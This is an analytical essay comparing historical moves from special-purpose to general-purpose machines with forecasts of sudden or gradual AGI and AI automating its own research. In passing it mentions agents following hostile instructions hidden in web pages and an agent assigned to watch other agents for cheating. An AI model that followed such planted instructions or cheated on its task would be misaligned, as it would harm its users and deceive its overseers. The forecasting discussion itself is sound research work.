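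AI has improved more abruptly on some single tasks than on broad tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports a literature search that found only a few tasks on which one model scored at chance and the next larger one scored above 90%. In its two examples, mathematical word problems and a test chosen to trip models up, training the larger model took about ten times as much computing power. On broad tests, researchers could forecast scores across a tenfold increase in computing power with errors of up to 20 percentage points. A model could therefore do noticeably better than forecast, but a jump from failing broad tests to mastering them would have exceeded those errors.

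The other three cases are weaker matches. Trades differed in how much jerkiness they could tolerate in a steam engine's motion, so there was no single point at which steam became useful to all of them. Cheap electricity likewise reached factories one district at a time. Graphics chips became general in several steps, and sales for games had already covered the cost of most of them.

Household buyers moved in the opposite direction, from one general-purpose motor to separate appliances with their own motors, because cheaper small motors reduced the cost of the separate appliances faster than the cost of the shared motor.

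### Power, information and the return of special-purpose machines

Machines that process information have improved much faster than machines that supply power. By Crafts's figures, the coal needed for a given amount of steam power fell from 30 pounds before Watt to 2 pounds in the early twentieth century, a fifteenfold improvement in about 140 years. In the first decade after 1945, the cost of computing fell fast enough to match that improvement in about six years.

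Software can also spread without the long wait for new buildings that held back electric motors. *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, by AI Impacts, notes that nobody has to build a factory to use a new algorithm. Elsewhere, AI Impacts doubts that copying causes jumps by itself, though it says copying can spread an existing jump faster. A better audio player, for example, replaces a slightly worse one that people had already copied onto the same computers. AI is also harder to copy than an audio player, because every extra user takes up time on expensive chips that somebody has to manufacture and power.

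Generality has not always lasted. Tractors still do most field jobs, but harvesting machines now have their own engines, and the shared household motor has largely disappeared. Scientific computing has moved back and forth between general-purpose and special-purpose machines. Scientists did almost all their calculations on general-purpose computers until the late 1970s, according to *The GRAPE-4, a Teraflops Stellar Dynamics Computer*, which describes a machine built to simulate the motion of stars. In the 1980s several groups of physicists built special-purpose computers. But general-purpose chips were improving so quickly that the next generation could soon overtake a specialised design, as *The Hardware Lottery* recounts. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) reported that ordinary processors were displacing specialised mainframe processors in many supercomputers.

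Specialised circuits then became attractive again because general-purpose chips were improving more slowly. *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) expected an "explosion" in their use. *Arch2030* (2016) estimated that a specialised circuit can do an operation with as little as one ten-thousandth of the energy that software on a general-purpose chip needs, but it found that these circuits had succeeded commercially only in enormous markets such as video games.

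A return to special-purpose machines can also help the next general-purpose ones. The physicists of the 1980s had to make many processors cooperate on one calculation, and their solutions influenced most of the highly parallel general-purpose computers that followed. More recently, *KHARMA* (2024), a work on astrophysics software, notes that Intel has added circuits for AI arithmetic, called AMX, to general-purpose processors. Designers can now put both kinds of circuits on the same chip, so buyers don't always have to choose between them.

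## What the cases can and cannot show about AI

Forecasters use the same history to support opposite predictions about AI. Some expect general AI to arrive suddenly, while others expect a long series of steps like those that took the steam engine from mines to mills.

In his analysis of the classic arguments for sudden AI progress, Ben Garfinkel separates the claim that general AI will emerge suddenly from the claim that progress will become explosive once it exists. Either could be true without the other, though people often conflate them. The Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells far higher than any earlier gun, but rapid improvement in guns did not follow. AI could instead become general gradually and then speed up its own development. The history of machines is mostly evidence about the first claim, because machines such as tractors did not design their successors.

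### Minds as universal explainers

David Deutsch has a theoretical reason to expect a jump. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he describes people as universal explainers, who can come to understand anything that any other being could. If aliens had an explanation too long or complicated for a human brain, people could use computers for the extra memory and speed. Deutsch concludes that no kind of explanation is permanently closed to people. On this view a mind can't be half universal, so the ability to create explanations has to arrive all at once. He also thinks nobody yet understands how that ability works, and that improving chatbots therefore brings AGI no closer.

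So far, general models have gained tasks gradually, from GPT-2's poor summaries to ChatGPT's answers to plain requests. Deutsch's defenders can reply that none of these systems creates explanations, so the jump is still to come. This is harder to argue now that Claude, a general model, has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, in a proof that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Still, proving someone else's conjecture may not be what Deutsch means by explaining.

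Deutsch's argument would be easier to judge if it named something a system must be able to do, such as learn from experience. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, 2025) that a system built like OpenAI's o3 cannot acquire new skills from experience unless its developer retrains it. If a later system overcame that limit in a single step and then mastered one field after another, Deutsch's account would look much stronger. But crossing a threshold in principle may not matter in practice, as with the Z3.

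### Humans and other apes

In an exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued from evolution. He pointed out that humans were never selected for inventing guns or space shuttles, yet human brains can do both. If intelligence were only a collection of separate skills, each would have had to evolve slowly. He inferred that there must be "deep keys" to intelligence, which gave humans a sudden and enormous advantage over other animals. He thought AI researchers were in the position evolution was in before humans, and that because they had to work hard on every special-purpose system, they wrongly concluded that general ones were impossible.

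AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, not for the things that humans are good at, and it is unclear that humans were disproportionately better than earlier apes at achieving that success. AI developers, by contrast, aim directly at useful abilities. If they had directed evolution, they could probably have made an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain and humanlike but somewhat weaker abilities.

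Language and shared knowledge may also explain more of human success than individual brainpower does. One participant in the Overcoming Bias exchange dated the start of modern human behaviour to about 50,000 years ago, some 150,000 years after modern bodies appeared. Archaeologists dispute such dates, but a long delay would suggest that the brain alone was not enough to produce that behaviour.

A related argument is that human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, so a moderate increase in computing hardware might also produce a disproportionately large gain in AI. AI Impacts answers that if extra hardware were such good value, developers would be using enormous amounts of it well before they reached AGI. A jump would then require extra hardware to become good value suddenly.

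Evidence since 2019 partly supports each side. Yudkowsky was right that one method could replace many separate systems, and GPT-2 learned several tasks while training only to predict text, much as human brains learned to design spacecraft. But the comparison with apes is a poor guide to how the gains arrived. After developers trained a small version of GPT-3 to follow instructions, people preferred its output to that of the full-sized original. That small model resembles the small-brained but humanlike animal in AI Impacts' reply.

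Another participant in the exchange accepted that gradual improvement sometimes reaches a "sweet spot", as it did with flight, eyes and computers. He added that people could describe the potential of computers and nuclear energy in some detail decades before they could build the machines. By that reasoning, experts should see general AI coming. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that in 2021, AI like ChatGPT seemed decades away, which suggests that many experts would not see it coming. But GPT-3 had been available for a year by then, so part of the surprise came from people not looking closely at existing systems.

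### Whether anyone would pay for generality

In May 1997, days after a computer beat the world chess champion, Hanson (1997) asked in *Is Software Generality Overrated?* whether the benefits of general AI would justify its drawbacks. He didn't doubt that it would one day be possible, but he thought general software would run more slowly and take longer to write, test and maintain. People would also have to write down all the common sense they rely on. The benefit seemed modest to him, because people already have more generality than their jobs let them use. If computers took the routine tasks and people kept the general thinking, the boundary between them might move slowly.

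Hanson's account held up well for about twenty years, while companies sold separate programs for chess, speech recognition and translation. The cost changed when language models learned a great deal of common sense from ordinary text. Nobody had to write it out for them, and a developer could spread the cost of training over every task.

His comparison is still useful with new numbers. Suppose a company can build a narrow system for $50,000 and run it for a tenth of a cent per use, or use a general model that costs nothing to build but one cent per use. The narrow system is cheaper after about 5.6 million uses. If the general model's price falls to a fifth of a cent, the break-even point rises to 50 million uses. As the price falls steadily, tasks therefore move from narrow systems to general ones a few at a time, and the tasks with the most uses move last.

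### Slightly worse precursors

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes the best-known case for gradual change in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably have built one that is slightly worse. If the better system could transform the economy, the worse one would be valuable too, so people would already be using it. On this basis, he predicts that world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

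Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, while at 3% a year it takes more than 23 years. Growth that fast has not begun. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the journalist Derek Thompson found in May 2026 that American growth was still average and unemployment still below 5%. The prediction is therefore untested, but its premise has held up so far, since the leading models since GPT-3 have had somewhat worse predecessors that many people used.

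A slightly worse machine can be much less useful, though. Aeroplanes that could not quite cross the Atlantic were useless for transatlantic flight, and AI Impacts mentions half a word processor as another useless precursor.

Useful precursors might also exist without the public seeing them. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a discussion with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra worries that AI companies will use their systems mainly to speed up their own research and put just enough effort into products to keep investors interested. Progress could then be smooth inside the companies, while outsiders would encounter a very capable system with little preparation. Narayanan thinks this unlikely because he expects AI to learn much of what it needs from real use.

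### One algorithm, spare hardware and uneven skills

AI Impacts reviewed several other arguments for a jump and found none of them convincing. One is that intelligence might depend on a single simple idea, so that whoever found it would leap ahead. The group replies that people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused large jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, is a fair test of the argument because it was a fairly simple idea that proved extremely general. Yet ChatGPT came five years later, after companies had made the networks far larger and trained them to follow instructions.

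Another argument is that training a model takes much more computation than running it, so a company that finishes training AGI would already own enough hardware to run a huge number of copies. If training occupied 20,000 chips and each copy needed ten, 2,000 copies could start work the next day. AI Impacts answers that these copies would replace slightly worse software already running on the same chips, so the hardware could enlarge a jump but couldn't cause one.

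Uneven skills are a better reason to expect a jump. By the time a self-driving car can handle every situation well enough to replace a human driver, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety would then improve suddenly when such cars took over. Similarly, the first AI that can do a whole job may be superhuman at most of it.

AI Impacts objects that, by the same reasoning, this would happen whenever one kind of machine replaces another. It adds that people can usually work alongside a new technology before it can replace them. People have worked this way with AI models in office work and mathematics, using them for what they do well and doing the rest themselves. The objection is weaker for driving, where handing control back to a person in an emergency can be dangerous.

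### The ladder of generality

Narayanan and Kapoor place computers and AI models on the same "ladder of generality" in their 2025 essay. Each rung reduces the effort of getting a computer to do something new, which is much the same as the effort of switching it from one task to another. The rungs below are theirs, with examples added from the history of computing and AI.

| Rung | Work needed for a new task | Example |
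|---|---|---|
| Special-purpose hardware | Build another machine | Hollerith's tabulator |
| Programmable computer | Rewire it or prepare a new tape | ENIAC in 1945 |
| Stored-program computer | Write a program and load it | EDSAC |
| Machine learning | Collect examples and describe their features | Medical scan classifiers |
| Deep learning | Collect examples | DeepMind's Atari networks |
| Pretrained model | Supply a few examples | GPT-3 |
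| Instruction-tuned model | Describe the task | ChatGPT |

Just before ChatGPT's release, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2022) also likened earlier neural networks to special-purpose computers, and GPT to a general-purpose computer that runs programs written in ordinary language. The closest historical match is ENIAC's conversion in 1948. However, ENIAC carried out an instruction the same way every time when it was working, whereas a language model may not.

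The ladder fits the history of AI better than a single leap from narrow to general. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* covers much the same events but draws a sharper line, at the pretrained models that turned AI from an application into a general-purpose technology. The ladder makes the steps look equal in size, but nobody has measured them. Moving from new hardware to a new program might save a year of work, while moving from a few examples to a plain request might save ten minutes.

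Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the effort will fall to zero for every task. It has fallen a long way for translation and board games, but they expect it to stay high for tasks like driving, where mistakes have serious consequences and developers cannot simulate the work realistically.

Narayanan and colleagues' more specific doubts have a mixed record. In December 2024, they were not convinced by the evidence that models would keep improving as they did more computation per answer. They asked whether any real problem would benefit from a model writing millions of words or symbols. Contest results and proofs in 2026 have shown that very long or repeated attempts can help. But their prediction that the gains would be largest on problems with clearly correct answers has been right so far. In their own programming tests, repeated attempts stopped helping after about ten if the program that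 checked the answers made occasional mistakes. Nvidia's contest system gained from far more attempts, partly because it could use the contest's own scores as a guide.

### General ability from many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler questions whether general ability has to belong to one machine. He describes a world of separate AI services for tasks such as translating, designing circuits and developing new services. Together they could do nearly any task, though none would be a general agent with goals of its own. The range of tasks would widen one service at a time, much as a tractor's range widened with each new implement.

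A single model can now translate, write programs and answer medical questions, which makes it more general than this picture suggests. But the systems companies build around these models look more like Drexler's description. In May 2026 Google announced that a few dozen AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. The agents had specialised roles and passed work to one another, and one watched for cheating. Narayanan and colleagues criticised Google for calling this the result of a single prompt, since the prompt ran to thousands of lines. They also noted that Google had not checked whether the agents copied existing code.

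*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* applies a similar idea to management. Chief executives might hand most of their decisions to many narrow AI systems instead of one general system. From the outside, the two arrangements could be hard to tell apart. The difference matters to forecasters because a collection of narrow services, unlike a single general model, has no release date to mark when it became general.

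### A general assistant by 2026

Narayanan has said more clearly than most forecasters what would change his mind. In their April 2025 conversation, Cotra asked him to imagine that a fairly general personal assistant appeared in 2025 or 2026. It would work out of the box, and it would send emails and book flights well enough that he would want to use it. Narayanan said this would be "a big shift" and would "significantly change" his evaluation of how fast AI will affect the world.

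His reason was that the obstacles were varied. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, many people expected such assistants almost immediately. Developers then found that models were unreliable, lacked context, cost too much to run for long, and could follow hostile instructions hidden in a web page. If all these problems went away within a year or two, he would want to know how. In May 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that still nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel.

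Several companies launched personal agents in 2026. Siegler, writing as companies raced to release them, listed Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Google among the competitors and wondered whether the products would work this time. OpenAI introduced its agents, called Dots, in September and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Meta's agent in a month and a half.

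These products do the kinds of things that Cotra described, and they met her deadline. It is less certain that they work well enough, and the number of accounts cannot show whether they do. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, gives a reason for caution. Almost a year after OpenAI put reasoning models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. In Epoch AI's office test, no model met the standard the group expects of its staff. The test did not include these agents, but it also suggests that reliability was still a problem in late 2026.

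The launches are still evidence against the slower forecasts, because products that looked out of reach in spring 2025 were on sale 17 months later. They are weaker evidence for sudden effects on the economy, though Cotra gives a reason to expect those too. She thinks models may be unreliable mostly because they are weak at one or two things, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from a few examples. Once they reach human level at these, they could become reliable at many tasks at about the same time.

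### Six earlier machines, chosen for their success

Six earlier machines are very little evidence from which to forecast AI. Suppose that a certain kind of jump happens in 39% of all moves from special-purpose to general-purpose machines. Six cases picked at random would still all miss it about one time in twenty:

*(1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 0.05*

Even if none of the six cases had shown that kind of jump, the true rate could be well over a third. The evidence is weaker still because the cases are not independent. The microprocessor and the graphics chip both descend from the stored-program computer, and electric motors first drove the same line shafts that steam engines had driven.

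The cases are also not a random sample, because people remember these machines for their success, and general-purpose machines that failed have left fewer records. This could make the transitions look more or less abrupt than is typical. Machines that changed the world may have made larger jumps in capability than most, but a machine that people used for a century also had more time to improve gradually.

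The best reply is to look at larger samples. AI Impacts' 38 trends and Sempere's 50 technologies both suggest that large jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare. However, neither sample includes a measure of how many tasks a machine could do, so the six cases remain the closest evidence available. They are more useful for showing how a jump can happen than for estimating how often jumps happen.

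### Deciding afterwards what counted as general

People usually decide that a machine is general-purpose after seeing what it became. Salesmen called the Farmall general-purpose although it could not pick cotton, and Intel sold the 4004 as a programmable part before home computers were common. With hindsight, it is easy to make a transition look sudden by choosing a particular starting date, or slow by including enough early steps.

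The arrival of AGI is also hard to date. AI as Normal Technology contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, whose builders could not have missed the explosion. Some definitions of AGI refer to its effects on the economy, which depend on what people do with it. Others refer to humanlike thinking, which nobody knows how to observe, or to test scores, which developers can raise without making a system more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people will be able to recognise AGI only in retrospect. The novelist Robin Sloan wrote in January 2026 that AGI had already arrived, but that nobody would ever know exactly when (quoted in Willison 2026).

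Researchers can avoid part of the problem by choosing the measure in advance. Gunlogson published his estimate for row crops before the Farmall went on sale, so nobody can accuse him of choosing tasks to favor it. METR's lists of software tasks serve the same purpose for AI.

Fixed lists go out of date, and open-ended measures can fail to show progress. Cotra discusses a proposal to track the share of real software problems on the website GitHub that AI solves instead of people. Once AI can solve one kind of problem, programmers will use it for all problems of that kind, so the remaining problems will be those it can't solve. The measure could then stay flat while AI improved. Measuring AI by how well it runs a company has a similar problem, because each company competes with others that have the same AI.

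### Machines that help design their successors

Earlier machines helped to make better ones. Steam engines drained the coal mines that fuelled other steam engines, and engineers have long used computers to design chips. But people did nearly all of the inventing. AI can take over some of that work too. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

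AI Impacts replies that such feedback loops are common but rarely run fast or far enough to dominate everything else. AI as Normal Technology lists things that could slow this one. Researchers may need data from the real world, computing power is limited, and research fields tend to crowd around popular ideas and neglect better ones.

A simple model shows how much the remaining human work matters. Suppose that AI does a share *f* of the research at *s* times the human speed, and people do the rest at their usual pace:

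*speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)*

| Share of the research AI does | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI's share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

As long as people still do a quarter of the work, even infinitely fast AI can't make research more than four times as fast, which supports those who expect bottlenecks. But the last column also shows how steady automation could lead to a sudden speedup near the end, because going from 90% to 99% of the work automated adds far more speed than automating the first 90%. Similarly, corn farmers couldn't replace the whole team of horses until a tractor could do nearly every job.

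No historical machine lets us test the bottom rows of this table. In a footnote to their guide for readers of AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly. They still expect AI's effects to spread at human speed, because a better model does not change a company's habits or a country's laws.

### Software and factories

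American factory owners took about forty years to electrify, partly because they had to wait for old buildings to wear out. A software company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, so the electric motor seems to be a bad guide to AI.

AI as Normal Technology answers that adoption only begins when people get access to a machine. People who bought a computer and a dial-up connection in the 1990s had usually tried the internet at work or at a friend's house first, and they learned to use it as it slowly became cheaper and faster. AI companies have removed that waiting period, so everyone has to decide at once whether to use each new ability. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes adoption feel much faster than it is. In an earlier talk, Narayanan cited figures in which about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

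Those hours have probably grown a lot since, and products now reach users much faster than motors reached factories. The electric motor is still a useful comparison for work that people have to reorganise around AI, but less so for work that a company already does entirely on computers, where an agent can use the existing software without anyone having to rebuild anything.

For dangerous uses the comparison fails almost completely, because histories of adoption can show how long AI might take to reach every job but not where it could first cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change, so they rely on better defences, for example in computer security and public health, rather than on slow adoption. Cotra makes the same distinction, noting that the time AI takes to reach every job depends on the slowest adopters,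 while the first serious harm depends on the fastest.

### Why the same history divides people

Fisher and Severini divide people in the debate into "transformationalists", who think further AI development is bound to change society profoundly, and sceptics, who doubt it. They trace the disagreement largely to three questions that no test of an AI model can settle: whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and how technological change normally unfolds.

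The steam engine illustrates the third question. A sceptic can point out that steam's contribution to growth peaked about a century after Watt's invention. A transformationalist can reply that steam eventually helped to change nearly everything, and that AI is improving much faster than steam did. Both are right about steam, so more research on it would not settle their disagreement. *AI is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from gradual effects to the conclusion that AI continues the pattern of earlier technologies. The criticism is fair, because a new kind of machine could also spread slowly at first.

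New evidence about AI does not always help either. "AI as Normal Technology" gained readers in August 2025 after many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the paper, thought this was strange, because they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if the models improve quickly.

Narayanan told Cotra that it would be "really strong evidence", and would substantially change his views, if outsiders could look inside AI companies and saw AI systems leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads is a start on measuring this, but it does not cover purchasing or control over money.
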